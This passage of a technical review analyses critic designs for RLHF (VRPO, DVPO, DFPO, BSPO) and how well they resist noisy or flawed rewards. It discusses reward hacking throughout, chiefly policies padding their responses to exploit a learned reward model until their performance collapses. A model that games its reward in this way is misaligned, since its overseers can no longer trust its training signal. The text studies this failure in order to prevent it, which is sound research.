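The closest evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, who gave the critic the reference answers to their small set of mathematics problems. The critic's explained variance rose, and the policy's training reward improved faster. Accuracy on a separate mathematics competition also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and then declined. Because the rewards were correct, this was overfitting to a few problems, not reward hacking. In both cases, however, the policy keeps improving on the training reward after it has stopped improving on the real goal.

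But better predictions do not always speed up learning. Wei and colleagues also gave their mathematics critic the reference answer and a solution. At the last token, this critic explained 97% of the variance in reward, compared with 53% for a critic without the answer and solution. Yet the trained policies' accuracy on held-out problems differed by at most 0.9 points at any batch size. The two critics were almost equally accurate near the start of a response, and these runs used α = 1.5, which limits the critic's influence on the policy.

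## Can a critic be trained to ignore noise in the reward?

The methods in the previous section are meant to make the critic predict the reward more accurately. VRPO, published in August 2025 by Zhu and colleagues at Fudan University and the phone maker Honor, limits what the critic can learn from the reward, in the hope that it won't learn the reward's errors. In their main experiment, PPO and GRPO collapsed when trained against a learned reward model, and VRPO did not. But VRPO ended slightly below its starting point, and PPO had matched VRPO's best score early in training.

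### A bottleneck between the text and the prediction

An ordinary critic computes its prediction from a detailed internal representation of the text. VRPO first compresses that representation into a noisy code $z$, and a small network predicts the return from the code alone:

$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, and the critic learns both $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The aim is a code that contains as much information as possible about the return $Y$ and as little as possible about anything else in the text. With $I$ for mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another) and $\kappa$ for the strength of the compression, VRPO maximises

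$$I(Z;Y) - \kappa\, I(X;Z)$$

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a language model, so the critic minimises an approximate loss:

$$\big(V_\phi(z) - \hat V\big)^2 + \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)$$

The first term is the usual squared distance from the critic's target $\hat V$. The second penalizes the critic for every detail it encodes. The penalty is zero for a code that ignores the text, with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. Encoding a feature precisely requires a small $\sigma$, which increases the penalty.

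A simple case shows what this discards. Suppose that only the amount of padding affects the reward, that this amount is normally distributed, and that one standard deviation more of it adds $a$ to the reward. Minimising the loss then gives a critic whose average prediction reflects a share

$$1 - \frac{\kappa}{2a^2}$$

of the padding's effect, or none of it if this number is negative. With $\kappa = 0.02$ and $a = 0.2$, the share is 75%, so the prediction rises by 0.15 where the reward rises by 0.2. An effect of 0.1 or less disappears completely, while 94% of an effect of 0.4 survives.

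The bottleneck therefore removes weak predictors of the reward first, whether or not they are related to quality. If a useful explanation and padding changed the reward by the same amount, it would shrink both effects equally. It would discard a large bonus for length among the last. The bottleneck is better suited to random error, because it makes it harder for the critic to memorise accidental details of individual responses.

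### Preserving what the critic knows about language

VRPO's other addition uses the part of a language model that turns internal features into next-token probabilities, called the language-model head. An ordinary critic has no use for this part. VRPO attaches a frozen copy to the critic and adds two losses:

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \sum_{t \in T_{\text{ent}}} H\big[P_V(\cdot \mid s_t)\big], \qquad L_{\text{ppl}} = \sum_{t \in T_{\text{ppl}}} -\log P_V(y_t \mid s_t)$$

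$P_V$ is the next-token distribution that the head computes from the critic's features. $H$ is its entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The entropy loss pushes the critic's features towards confident predictions, and the perplexity loss pushes them towards predicting the token that actually follows. If the head assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three tokens, the entropy is 1.03, and the perplexity loss is 1.61 if the least likely token comes next. Each loss has a weight of 0.5 and applies only to the most uncertain 80% of tokens.

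Because the head is frozen, the critic can lower these losses only by changing its features. This keeps the features useful for modelling language while the critic learns to predict rewards. A pretrained model's features may well distinguish padding from explanation, and these losses could help preserve that distinction. But neither loss contains information about which answers are good, so the critic still learns from the noisy reward how to turn its features into a prediction.

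### One training iteration

VRPO changes PPO's training loop in two places. First, for each partial response, the critic samples the random $\varepsilon$ and predicts a value from the resulting code. Second, the critic's training step minimises the sum of the squared error, the compression penalty and the two language losses. GAE and the policy's clipped update stay the same.

The procedure uses the noisy reward to compute both the advantages and the critic's target, and it has no step that identifies unreliable rewards. The random draw also adds some noise to the predictions.

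Zhu and colleagues do not report λ, a serious omission because λ affects how much reward error the critic can filter out. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic is only a baseline, so it could not remove a systematic error from the average update. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward would enter the first token's advantage in a 95-token response with a weight of only 0.008, and the critic would determine nearly everything else. They also omit the discount factor, the value of $\kappa$ and the coefficient of any KL penalty, stating in the appendix only that the remaining parameters are "set properly".

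### The dialogue experiment

Honor's assistant answers phone calls for a user, following instructions such as confirming a delivery or asking about a discount. Zhu and colleagues trained a reward model on 36,000 labelled samples from a private collection of these dialogues, then trained policies against it on another 80,000 conversations. Both networks started from Qwen3-8B-Base, fine-tuned on the same collection. In the test, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the caller. The score averages three measures: whether the assistant completed the task, whether it handled the details of the request, and whether its replies were fluent and appropriate.

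| Training step | GRPO | PPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 85.87% | 85.87% | 85.87% |
| 250 | 83.63% | 88.17% | 88.13% |
| 500 | 48.10% | 81.40% | 88.07% |
| 750 | 39.10% | 52.40% | 85.33% |
| 1,000 | 36.27% | 48.07% | 83.77% |
| End | 36.17% | 40.13% | 83.80% |

VRPO prevented the collapse and finished more than 43 points ahead of PPO. However, a developer who tested the PPO policy at step 250 and stopped there would have had a model as good as VRPO's best. VRPO's final model was about two points worse than the one it started from, and its task completion had fallen from 72.1% to 68.9%.

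VRPO's main practical benefit here is that the stopping point matters less. Stopping at step 500 would have lost a PPO user nearly seven points and a VRPO user almost nothing. That is useful when reliable tests are expensive, though running the GPT-4o test every 250 steps was evidently affordable here. The checkpoints are too far apart to show where either method peaked.

*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, uses the Honor dialogues to test a critic that predicts a range of outcomes. It limits the number of training steps because some methods deteriorated badly in longer runs. After this shorter training, PPO scored 85.20%, close to the starting model's 86.26%. REINFORCE++, which has no critic, scored 83.85%, while GRPO had already fallen to 28.75%.

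The VRPO paper attributes most of the collapse to length hacking. Average response length stayed between 94 and 95 under VRPO but rose sharply under PPO and GRPO. This fits the explanation but does not establish whether the collapse or the increase in length came first. A policy that stays closer to its starting point will also change its response length less, whatever its critic has learned.

Zhu and colleagues tried the same idea on the reward model instead of the critic. That run ended at 47.67%, 7.5 points above ordinary PPO and 36 points below VRPO. They take this as evidence that the critic is the better place to deal with noise. The technique did have a much larger effect in the critic. But a reward model with a bottleneck is still a fixed target that the policy can learn to exploit, whereas a bottleneck in the critic may also weaken or slow the policy's updates. If VRPO's benefit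 came from slower learning, the result would look much the same.

### Mathematics and science with majority-vote labels

The other experiments use questions with definite answers but hide the correct answers. A model answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. For one set of experiments, Zhu and colleagues labelled 39,000 mathematics problems this way, using five answers per problem, and kept the 31,209 where at least three answers agreed.

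Errors in majority-vote labels are systematic. Suppose a model answers 12 to a problem half the time and 15, the correct answer, 30% of the time. The majority label will usually be 12, and then every response that reaches 12 is rewarded while correct responses get nothing. Flipping 25% of rewards at random would halve the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers, but a wrong majority label reverses that difference for the problem. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, studies when noise only slows learning and when it reverses it.

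The distinction also affects which remedies work. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that corrections designed for independent random errors brought no significant improvement when the errors depended on the question. It also criticizes earlier work for modeling errors as random flips, since practical checkers usually apply fixed rules.

A restricted critic might still help in this setting, because wrong labels are specific to particular problems while signs of sound reasoning recur across thousands of them. If the bottleneck kept the critic from memorising individual labels, its predictions would depend more on those general signs, and with λ below 1 those predictions would influence the update. This is probably the best theoretical case for VRPO. A restricted critic would not protect against a bias that the labels share across many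 problems.

The largest improvement over PPO came with the weaker model, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME24 | Minerva-Math | AMC23 | Average | Average without AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 71.60 | 6.67 | 18.75 | 52.50 | 37.38 | 47.62 |
| GRPO | 50.40 | 0.00 | 13.60 | 22.50 | 21.63 | 28.83 |
| PPO | 67.40 | 13.33 | 19.12 | 35.83 | 33.92 | 40.78 |
| λ-GRPO | 74.00 | 10.00 | 18.38 | 56.67 | 39.76 | 49.68 |
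| VRPO | 72.20 | 23.33 | 19.85 | 50.00 | 41.35 | 47.35 |

VRPO again avoided the damage that PPO and GRPO suffered. But without AIME24, a competition with only 30 problems, it scored slightly below the starting model instead of above it. Zhu and colleagues attribute GRPO's collapse to its lack of a value model. The λ-GRPO row suggests otherwise. That method, which reweights responses by length (its λ is unrelated to GAE), has no critic either, yet it improved on the starting model with or without AIME24.

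The revised paper adds three tests of science and factual knowledge and compares VRPO with more methods. With the weaker model, Dr. GRPO, which also has no critic, averaged 23.65% over the seven tests, and VRPO averaged 25.08%. The difference disappears when AIME24 is excluded. One AIME24 problem changes the score on that test by 3.3 points and the seven-test average by almost half a point, so VRPO's lead amounts to three problems.

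| Model | Tests | Start | Dr. GRPO | λ-GRPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | All seven | 22.37 | 23.65 | 24.08 | 25.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Without AIME24 | 24.99 | 25.37 | 26.43 | 25.38 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | All seven | 30.78 | 32.19 | 32.68 | 34.56 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Without AIME24 | 30.08 | 31.44 | 31.46 | 32.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | All seven | 34.64 | 36.59 | 37.95 | 38.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | Without AIME24 | 33.47 | 35.19 | 35.39 | 36.72 |

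With AIME24 excluded, VRPO stays about a point ahead of both methods on the two Qwen3 models. But on the smallest model, the best alternative is ordinary GRPO, which scores 32.28% on the same six tests, only 0.3 points below VRPO.

Some of the scores should also be read with caution. The original version of the paper reported an AIME24 score of 33.33% for VRPO with Qwen3-8B, below the starting model's 41.67%. The revised version reports 46.67% and leaves the other three mathematics scores unchanged. The science and knowledge scores are all below 6%. One of those tests, GPQA, normally has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. Either the researchers changed its format or the models often failed to give an answer that the grader could read.

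Zhu and colleagues repeated the Qwen3-8B mathematics run with four random seeds, and VRPO's average varied by less than half a point. They conclude that the improvements are statistically significant, but they repeated the runs only for VRPO, and testing significance would also require knowing how much the other methods vary.

In another set of experiments, the model was trained on the test questions themselves, with labels from 32 answers per question. VRPO averaged 25.84% over the seven tests, compared with 24.37% for GRPO, 23.80% for PPO and 22.32% before training. Without AIME24, VRPO still led GRPO by 1.4 points. Llama-3.1-8B gained less. Training on the test questions with VRPO raised its mathematics average from 25.31% to 26.14%, while PPO and GRPO lowered it. When it was trained on the separate problems, where only 42% of the labels were correct, all three methods lowered the average,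 with VRPO lowering it the least (to 24.85%).

### Ablations

The researchers removed or changed parts of VRPO one at a time to find out which ones matter. In these runs, they trained on the test questions and used the four mathematics tests.

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.38 |
| PPO | 39.52 |
| GRPO | 40.31 |
| VRPO with the bottleneck only | 38.52 |
| VRPO with the language losses only | 39.30 |
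| VRPO with ordinary next-token training of the critic instead of the language losses | 39.51 |
| VRPO's language losses applied to the policy instead of the critic | 37.90 |
| Full VRPO | 42.41 |
| Full VRPO with a two-layer bottleneck | 42.80 |

Each part alone improves on the starting model, but by less than ordinary PPO does. The paper concludes from these improvements that the two parts reinforce each other. If both filtered noise, though, one would expect each alone to do slightly better than PPO. They may work only in combination, for instance because the bottleneck discards useful information unless the language losses protect it. The differences may also be partly chance, since 2.5 points of full VRPO's 2.9-point lead over PPO come from AIME24 and AMC23, which together have 70 problems.

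The result also depends on the share of tokens that receive the language losses. The average was 38.56% with the losses on 20% of tokens, 42.41% on 80% and 41.15% on all tokens. The paper's main results use 80%, which was the best of nine settings on the same tests that the paper reports, so its score probably overstates its performance somewhat. But 80% was also the best of three settings when a separate language model was used to select the uncertain tokens, so the pattern is not purely due to chance in one run.

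The critic's explained variance rose steadily during training, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that the critic learns effectively despite the noise. But the returns used to calculate explained variance come from the noisy labels, so a critic that ignored wrong labels would score lower.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o to pick out the keywords in each answer and counted how many were among the 20 tokens with the highest advantages. The overlap was 26.8% for VRPO and 24.0% for PPO. It was higher for VRPO on all four mathematics tests but lower on two of the other three tests. Even a large overlap would show only that the critic assigns credit to important words, which can also appear in wrong answers.

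### Evidence from other groups

No other group seems to have repeated the VRPO experiments, and the most striking result is hard to reproduce because the dialogue data are private. Shan and colleagues mention VRPO briefly in their work on generative critics but do not include it in their experiments. They call its architecture complex and object that neither VRPO nor similar methods isolate the effect of value-function accuracy on performance.

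Random reward errors can be reduced without a critic. *Noise-corrected GRPO* argues that comparing responses within a group already dampens errors in individual rewards. Correcting for estimated error rates improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

The nearest independent experiment also has no separate critic. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, derive a value function from the policy's own probabilities. For each response, they sum the logarithms of the ratios between the policy's and the starting model's token probabilities, subtract the expected sum, and scale the result by $\beta$. A value loss trains the policy to make this total match the response's reward minus the group average:

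$$\mathcal{L}_V = \tfrac12\Big[\sum_t \beta\,(\ell_t - \mathrm{KL}_t) - (R - \bar R)\Big]^2$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the logarithm of the ratio at token $t$, and $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is its expected value. Each term of the sum then serves as a token-level advantage in a PPO-style update. The reward affects the policy directly through the value loss, but unlike in GRPO, it does not multiply the advantages. The researchers suggest that this makes the policy less sensitive to wrong rewards.

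Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on math problems and flipped each reward with a probability of 25%. After 200 steps, VIMPO averaged 35.9% over four benchmarks and GRPO averaged 32.2%. With correct rewards and full training, the averages were 39.5% and 37.4%. VIMPO's larger lead with noisy rewards might reflect resistance to noise, but VIMPO also learned faster, which would widen its lead when training stops early. The experiment used one seed per method and did not compare VIMPO with PPO. Random flips are also the easier kind of error to ignore, so the experiment provides little evidence about length hacking.

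### Filtering, slower learning or regularisation?

One of several possible explanations for VRPO's dialogue result, and the one Zhu and colleagues favour, is that the critic filters out the reward model's errors. The critic can do this only if λ is below 1 and it undervalues the responses that the reward model overrates. Its training doesn't teach it which responses those are, so the filtering would depend on the bottleneck and the language losses happening to suppress the right features.

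VRPO might also move the policy more slowly. PPO passed through VRPO's final score of 83.80% somewhere between steps 250 and 500, so VRPO's whole run could correspond to the first part of PPO's. The nearly constant response length fits this too. But VRPO had improved as much as PPO by step 250, which a uniformly slower method probably would not have done. VRPO could still have slowed down later, or PPO could have peaked well before the first checkpoint.

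VRPO may also act as a regulariser, keeping the policy near the starting model much as a KL penalty does. The paper reports no KL coefficient, so it is unclear how strongly the PPO baseline was restrained. In Gao and colleagues' gold-and-proxy experiment, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. If VRPO works this way, a well-tuned KL penalty might achieve the same result with less computation.

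PPO's critic may also have been unusually poor. Zhu and colleagues plot PPO's advantages for a correct answer and find that they rise towards the end, which they link to length hacking. A critic that predicts the same value $v$ at every token produces this pattern even when the reward is correct, because the advantage $k$ tokens before the end is $\lambda^k(R - v)$. With $R - v = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantage is 0.50 at the last token, 0.30 ten tokens earlier and 0.04 fifty tokens earlier. The plot may therefore show the value flattening described earlier, in which case any method that makes the critic's predictions more informative might help. The rise also suggests that $\lambda$ was below 1 in that run.

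Varying λ could help separate these explanations. One could train policies against a reward model with a known bonus for length, using PPO and VRPO at both $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 1$, and measure a gold reward throughout. If VRPO's protection comes from filtering, most of it should disappear at $\lambda = 1$. Plotting the gold reward against the KL divergence from the starting model, instead of against training steps, would test whether VRPO only slows the policy down, in which case its curve should coincide with PPO's. Adding PPO runs with several KL coefficients and learning rates would show whether ordinary regularisation protects against the length bonus as well as VRPO does.

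It would also help to test the critic directly on pairs of partial responses that differ only in padding or only in quality. Suppose the reward model scores the padded response 0.4 higher in the first kind of pair and the better response 0.4 higher in the second. A critic that filters errors would predict a gap well below 0.4 for padding but close to 0.4 for quality. If both gaps shrink equally, the bottleneck has only made the critic less sensitive.

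## Does predicting a range of outcomes make the critic more robust?

VRPO restricts the information the critic uses. DVPO, which Zhu and colleagues published in December 2025, changes what the critic predicts. Its "distributional" critic estimates the range of rewards that a partial response could earn, not only their average. In dialogue training, GRPO collapsed but DVPO did not, and DVPO's successor, DFPO, stayed stable in longer runs in which PPO collapsed too. Both methods usually beat PPO on mathematics and science. But DVPO suppresses unusually low value estimates and preserves unusually high ones, whereas reward hacking exploits rewards that are too high.

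### From one prediction to 200

Suppose a policy could finish a half-written answer in five equally likely ways, with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. An ordinary critic learns the average, 4. A distributional critic with five outputs could learn the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles, which here are the five scores. (The 90% quantile is the lowest score that at least 90% of outcomes do not exceed.) Now suppose another half-written answer always scores 4. The ordinary critic gives both answers the same value, but the distributional critic predicts 4 for all five quantiles of the second.

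The standard training loss, as Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, charges different prices for predictions that are too low and too high. For the quantile at level $\tau$, with prediction $\theta$ and actual return $G$, it is

$$\rho_\tau = \tau\,(G-\theta)\ \text{ if } G \ge \theta, \qquad \rho_\tau = (1-\tau)\,(\theta - G)\ \text{ if } G < \theta$$

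At the 90% level, the loss is 0.9 for a prediction one point too low and 0.1 for one that is one point too high, so the prediction settles near the top of the range.

DVPO's critic has three output heads on a shared network. Each head predicts 200 quantiles, and the critic averages the heads. It then applies GAE to every quantile $j$ separately, and the policy receives the average of the results:

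$$\hat A_{t,j} = r_t + V_j(s_{t+1}) - V_j(s_t) + \lambda \hat A_{t+1,j}, \qquad \hat A_t = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{j=1}^{200} \hat A_{t,j}$$

Averaging the first formula over the quantiles gives ordinary GAE with the mean prediction as the critic, so the predicted range affects the policy only through its mean. The earlier results about critics therefore still apply. At $\lambda = 1$, DVPO cannot change the policy's average update, and below 1 it can do so only by changing the mean prediction. The paper's training settings include seven loss weights but not $\lambda$.

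Predicting a range of outcomes can still improve the critic's estimate of the mean. *Start Classifying* (2026) divides the possible values into 101 bins, trains the critic to give each bin a probability, and passes only the mean of that distribution to PPO. With correct rewards and $\lambda = 1$, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average over five mathematics competitions from 15.9% to 18.7% and lowered the critic's squared error in predicting success by 19%. A critic with the same bins scored only 14.9% when its training target was a single bin instead of a smooth spread over neighbouring ones, so the size of the output layer does not explain the gain. *DisPPO*, which uses quantiles, also reports gains over existing methods, including in preference-based training.

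### How DVPO reshapes the tails

DVPO adds seven losses to quantile regression. Its lower tail consists of the lowest 20 quantiles and its upper tail of the highest 20.

| Added loss | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Risk weighting | 0.3 | Fits the low quantiles more closely |
| Lower-tail mean | 0.5 | Matches the lower tail's average to the target's |
| Upper-tail mean | 0.3 | Matches the upper tail's average to the target's |
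| Mean shift | 0.2 | Penalises a mean prediction below the target's mean, but not one above it |
| Tail shape | 0.1 | Limits the lower tail's spread and keeps up the upper tail's |
| Curvature | 0.2 | Favours wider gaps between quantiles towards both ends |
| Agreement | 0.1 | Pulls the three heads together |

The tail-shape loss contains the asymmetry that gives the method its character. With $[x]_+$ for $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, it is

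$$\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{low}}(\text{prediction}) - \mathrm{Var}_{\text{low}}(\text{target})\big]_+ + \big[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{up}}(\text{target}) - \mathrm{Var}_{\text{up}}(\text{prediction})\big]_+$$

If the target variance is 0.04 in both tails, a predicted variance of 0.09 adds 0.05 to the loss in the lower tail only, and a predicted variance of 0.01 adds 0.03 in the upper tail only.

The effect depends on λ. For a token that comes $k$ tokens before the last, the target for quantile $j$ is

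$$\lambda^k R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{k}\lambda^{l-1}V_j(s_{t+l})$$

The reward $R$ is the same for every quantile, so all the spread in the target comes from the critic's later predictions. At $\lambda = 1$ the target has no spread, so the first half of the tail-shape loss would squeeze the lower tail towards a single point, and the second half would do nothing.

### DVPO's results

In the Honor dialogue setting, Zhu and colleagues trained policies on 50,952 conversations about everyday services and tested them on that subject and four others.

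| Subject | Start | PPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday services | 86.73 | 84.20 | 88.13 |
| Transport and travel | 84.50 | 86.07 | 87.73 |
| Health | 90.23 | 90.87 | 87.67 |
| Social life and entertainment | 87.13 | 81.00 | 87.67 |
| Finance | 82.70 | 83.87 | 82.73 |
| Average | 86.26 | 85.20 | 86.79 |

DVPO improved on the starting model by half a point, and PPO beat DVPO on two of the four new subjects. GRPO averaged only 28.75%. These runs were short, so the PPO score is not comparable to the 40.13% from the end of the longer VRPO runs.

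*DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, reports dialogue scores throughout training. Its step-500 scores for PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++ match the DVPO paper's on all three measures of dialogue quality, so the DVPO paper compared the methods at step 500. PPO had scored 88.8% at step 250, two points more than DVPO, so stopping PPO early would have worked better than replacing its critic.

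The rewards for mathematics came from majority-vote labels, as in the VRPO experiments. The next table gives average scores for Qwen3-8B over the same seven tests, with and without AIME24. The two papers report different scores for some of the same methods.

| Method | DVPO paper, all seven | Without AIME24 | DFPO paper, all seven | Without AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 34.64 | 33.47 | 34.64 | 33.47 |
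| PPO | 34.72 | 34.40 | 34.80 | 34.49 |
| GRPO | 35.28 | 35.33 | 35.39 | 35.45 |
| REINFORCE++ | 36.65 | 35.26 | 38.10 | 36.11 |
| Dr. GRPO | 36.75 | 35.37 | 38.23 | 36.83 |
| DVPO | 39.70 | 36.88 | – | – |
| DFPO | – | – | 39.34 | 36.74 |

DVPO beats PPO by an average of 5.0 points across all seven tests, and by 2.5 points without AIME24. In the later paper's figures, Dr. GRPO, which has no critic, does as well as either distributional method when AIME24 is excluded. The evidence from training on science questions is stronger. In that setting, DVPO averaged 39.63% and PPO 37.34%, and DVPO still led by 1.8 points without AIME24.

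The improvement came from the components added to quantile regression. In the science runs, quantile regression alone averaged 36.63%, less than ordinary PPO. Adding the agreement loss raised the average to 38.02%, the largest single gain, although that loss treats high and low values alike. Adding the tail means raised it to 38.42%, the mean-shift penalty to 38.65%, and the shape and curvature losses to 39.63%. About 0.7 points of that last gain came from AIME24.

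The method also needs careful tuning. Zhu and colleagues tried six other variants, three with different risk intervals and three with different numbers of quantiles, and three of the six scored below PPO. They compared the settings on the same tests they report, so the chosen combination probably looks somewhat better than it is.

### Modelling values as a flow

DFPO, from February 2026, replaces the fixed list of quantiles with a flow, a learned rule for moving random numbers until they are distributed like the possible returns. The critic draws 50 numbers from a standard normal distribution. A network takes the partial response as input and gives each number a velocity. The numbers' positions after one unit of simulated time are the predicted returns.

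In training, the critic pairs a random starting number $x_0$ with a target return $x_1$, picks a time $u$ between 0 and 1, and fits the velocity of a straight path between them:

$$z_u = (1-u)\,x_0 + u\,x_1, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \big(v(z_u, u, s) - (x_1 - x_0)\big)^2$$

If the starting number is −0.5 and the target return is 1.5, the halfway point is 0.5 and the correct velocity is 2. Paths between many different pairs of numbers pass through the same point, so the network learns their average velocity there. An extra loss keeps the paths straight, which lets the critic make its predictions in one step. A second extra loss pulls those predictions towards the critic's current mean estimate. GAE works as in DVPO, and the policy again receives only the average prediction.

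Two details of DFPO fit poorly with its aim of resisting noise. First, it gives each state a training weight between 1 and 1.5 that rises with the flow's sensitivity to its starting number. If returns are normally distributed, that sensitivity equals their standard deviation, so states with noisier rewards get more weight. Zhu and colleagues justify this by treating such states as difficult cases that need stronger updates. Second, they describe DFPO as contracting the lower tail and expanding the upper one, but its loss formulas treat the two tails symmetrically. They illustrate the asymmetry with predictions for a single token.

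The dialogue scores hardly changed during training:

| Step | PPO | REINFORCE++ | DFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| 250 | 88.8 | 87.8 | 86.6 |
| 500 | 85.2 | 83.9 | 86.5 |
| 750 | 68.4 | 83.0 | 86.5 |
| 1,000 | 61.5 | 81.1 | 87.3 |
| End | 60.1 | 82.8 | 86.7 |

DFPO avoided PPO's collapse and, unlike VRPO, finished slightly above its starting point. But it never gained more than about a point, and a policy that had barely changed would produce a similar curve. The paper does not plot scores against distance from the starting model, which would help distinguish stability from a lack of learning.

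On science questions DFPO averaged 40.25%, slightly more than DVPO, but it did slightly worse than DVPO after training on mathematics and with a smaller model (33.75% against 34.47%). The main science result is the highest of four random seeds, which gave averages from 39.74% to 40.25%. In the ablations, adding the flow to a plain quantile critic raised the average from 36.63% to 38.32%. The tail-mean and curvature losses together added only 0.5 points, and the losses that steady the paths added 1.0. Setting the risk interval to zero in the full method lowered the average by 2.6 points, so the tail losses may matter more when combined with the other components.

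### The pessimistic alternative

Other researchers use distributional critics to lower high estimates. Kuznetsov and colleagues trained simulated robots with a critic that scores each possible action. If those scores contain random errors, the action with the highest score tends to be one whose error is positive, just as the best of 100 responses tends to have a reward that is too high. Their method pools the quantiles of five critics and drops the highest few, typically about 8%, from the training targets. In the example with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, dropping the top score lowers the average from 4 to 2.5. The method beat earlier ones on every robot task tested, by 25% on the hardest.

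A cruder form of pessimism takes the minimum of several predictions. If three heads predict 3.6, 4.0 and 4.3, the critic uses 3.6. Kuznetsov and colleagues object that this wastes the other estimates and cannot be finely adjusted. Zhu and colleagues used a PPO version as a baseline for DVPO. The baseline's training loss was stable, but on unfamiliar tasks its policy often wrote long, incoherent responses and broke the required format, so they could not give it a dialogue score.

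The test scores show a milder failure. After training on mathematics, the minimum-over-heads critic averaged 35.98%, better than PPO. After training on science, it averaged 36.23%, about a point worse than PPO but better than the starting model. The DFPO paper repeats both scores but describes the baseline as taking the lowest of 200 distributional predictions, a far more extreme rule than taking the lowest of a few heads, so it is unclear how pessimistic the tested critic was. Neither paper tried the moderate version that drops only the top few quantiles.

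Taking the minimum over value heads is also a limited way to detect reward errors, because heads trained on one reward model's scores all learn the same bonus for padding. Separately trained reward models, as in an ensemble, may differ in whether they give that bonus.

### Which errors does the design resist?

Zhu and colleagues contract the lower tail because they regard low deviations as noise and risk. They preserve the upper tail because they think high values carry information the policy needs to explore and to handle new tasks. They argue that taking the minimum discards that information. But they also note in their appendix that the minimum is resistant to anomalously high reward signals, which are the errors that reward hacking exploits.

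Damping low deviations makes some sense with majority-vote labels, because a wrong label gives correct answers a reward of zero. But the same label also rewards wrong answers. DVPO's asymmetry guards against the first error, the false rejection of correct answers. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, false rejections did less harm than false rewards for a recognisable feature.

An accurate mean prediction already averages out random error, so for this kind of error the asymmetry is unnecessary and can introduce a bias. Suppose DVPO's mean-shift penalty, at the weight of 0.2 that DVPO uses, is added to an ordinary squared-error critic. The critic would predict 0.50 for text that always earns 0.5, and 0.55 for text that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. At $\lambda = 0$, a token leading to the second text would get an advantage 0.05 higher than one leading to the first, although both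 texts earn the same on average. The size of the effect would differ in DVPO itself, but the penalty still pushes towards text with less predictable rewards.

Systematic error may not show up in the tails. In the padding example, every padded answer scores 0.9, so an accurate critic predicts 0.9 for all 200 quantiles, and the policy learns to pad as it would with an ordinary critic. To correct the bonus, the critic would have to predict a mean below 0.9, which the mean-shift penalty discourages.

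The tails of the predicted distribution could matter while an exploit is still rare. Suppose that 1% of the ways to finish a response trigger a false score of 10 and the rest score 1. The mean is 1.09, and two of the 200 quantiles are 10. Dropping the top 5% would lower the mean to 1.0 and, with $\lambda$ below 1, remove the extra credit from tokens that merely make the exploit more likely. DVPO's upper-tail losses preserve that credit. But a critic made pessimistic in this way would not stop the exploit, because the tokens that trigger it still receive the reward. At $\lambda = 1$, their advantage would rise from 8.91 to 9.0. The critic would also treat a rare, excellent answer that deserved a 10 the same way as a false 10.

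Using more of the distribution does not by itself solve this problem. *Beyond Scalar Critics* (Liu, Chen and colleagues) amplifies informative tails in the advantages themselves and reports a 24.1% improvement over PPO in mathematics. With a flawed reward model, this method could amplify false high scores. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the group average in critic-free training with a quantile, so one extremely high reward no longer makes ordinary responses look bad, but the response that received it still gets a large positive advantage.

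Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that "extreme reward corruption or mis-specified supervision can still degrade performance" under DVPO, and that DFPO's value estimates may eventually settle on wrong values if the reward is badly corrupted. Their experiments do not vary the amount or direction of the reward error, so they do not show how much corruption either method can withstand.

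## Can the value function keep the policy where the reward model is reliable?

VRPO and DVPO change how the critic learns, but the critic still learns what is good only from the flawed reward. Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), from Dai and colleagues, adds information about the text the reward model was trained on. When the policy writes a token that would be almost impossible in that text, the critic learns to predict a very low value, and the policy learns to avoid such tokens. In the paper's experiments, BSPO prevented over-optimisation with three reward models. An independent test gave mixed results. BSPO also cannot correct the reward model's errors on text similar to its training data.

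### An idea from offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and cannot try new ones. Its value estimates for actions missing from the record are guesses, and picking the highest estimate favours guesses that are too high. A common remedy is to restrict the agent to the record's support, meaning the actions that have a positive probability in it. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu et al.) describes methods that do this by constraining the policy.

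RLHF has a similar problem, because the policy can generate any response but the reward model is trained on a fixed set of comparisons. Dai and colleagues therefore borrow the idea of support and apply it through the value function.

They define the behaviour policy, written $\pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid s)$ here, as the probability that token $a$ comes next after text $s$ in the reward model's training data. A token is supported if this probability is above zero, and a response is supported if all of its tokens are.

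To estimate these probabilities, the researchers keep the reward model's language-model head, which developers normally discard, and train the network on two tasks at once:

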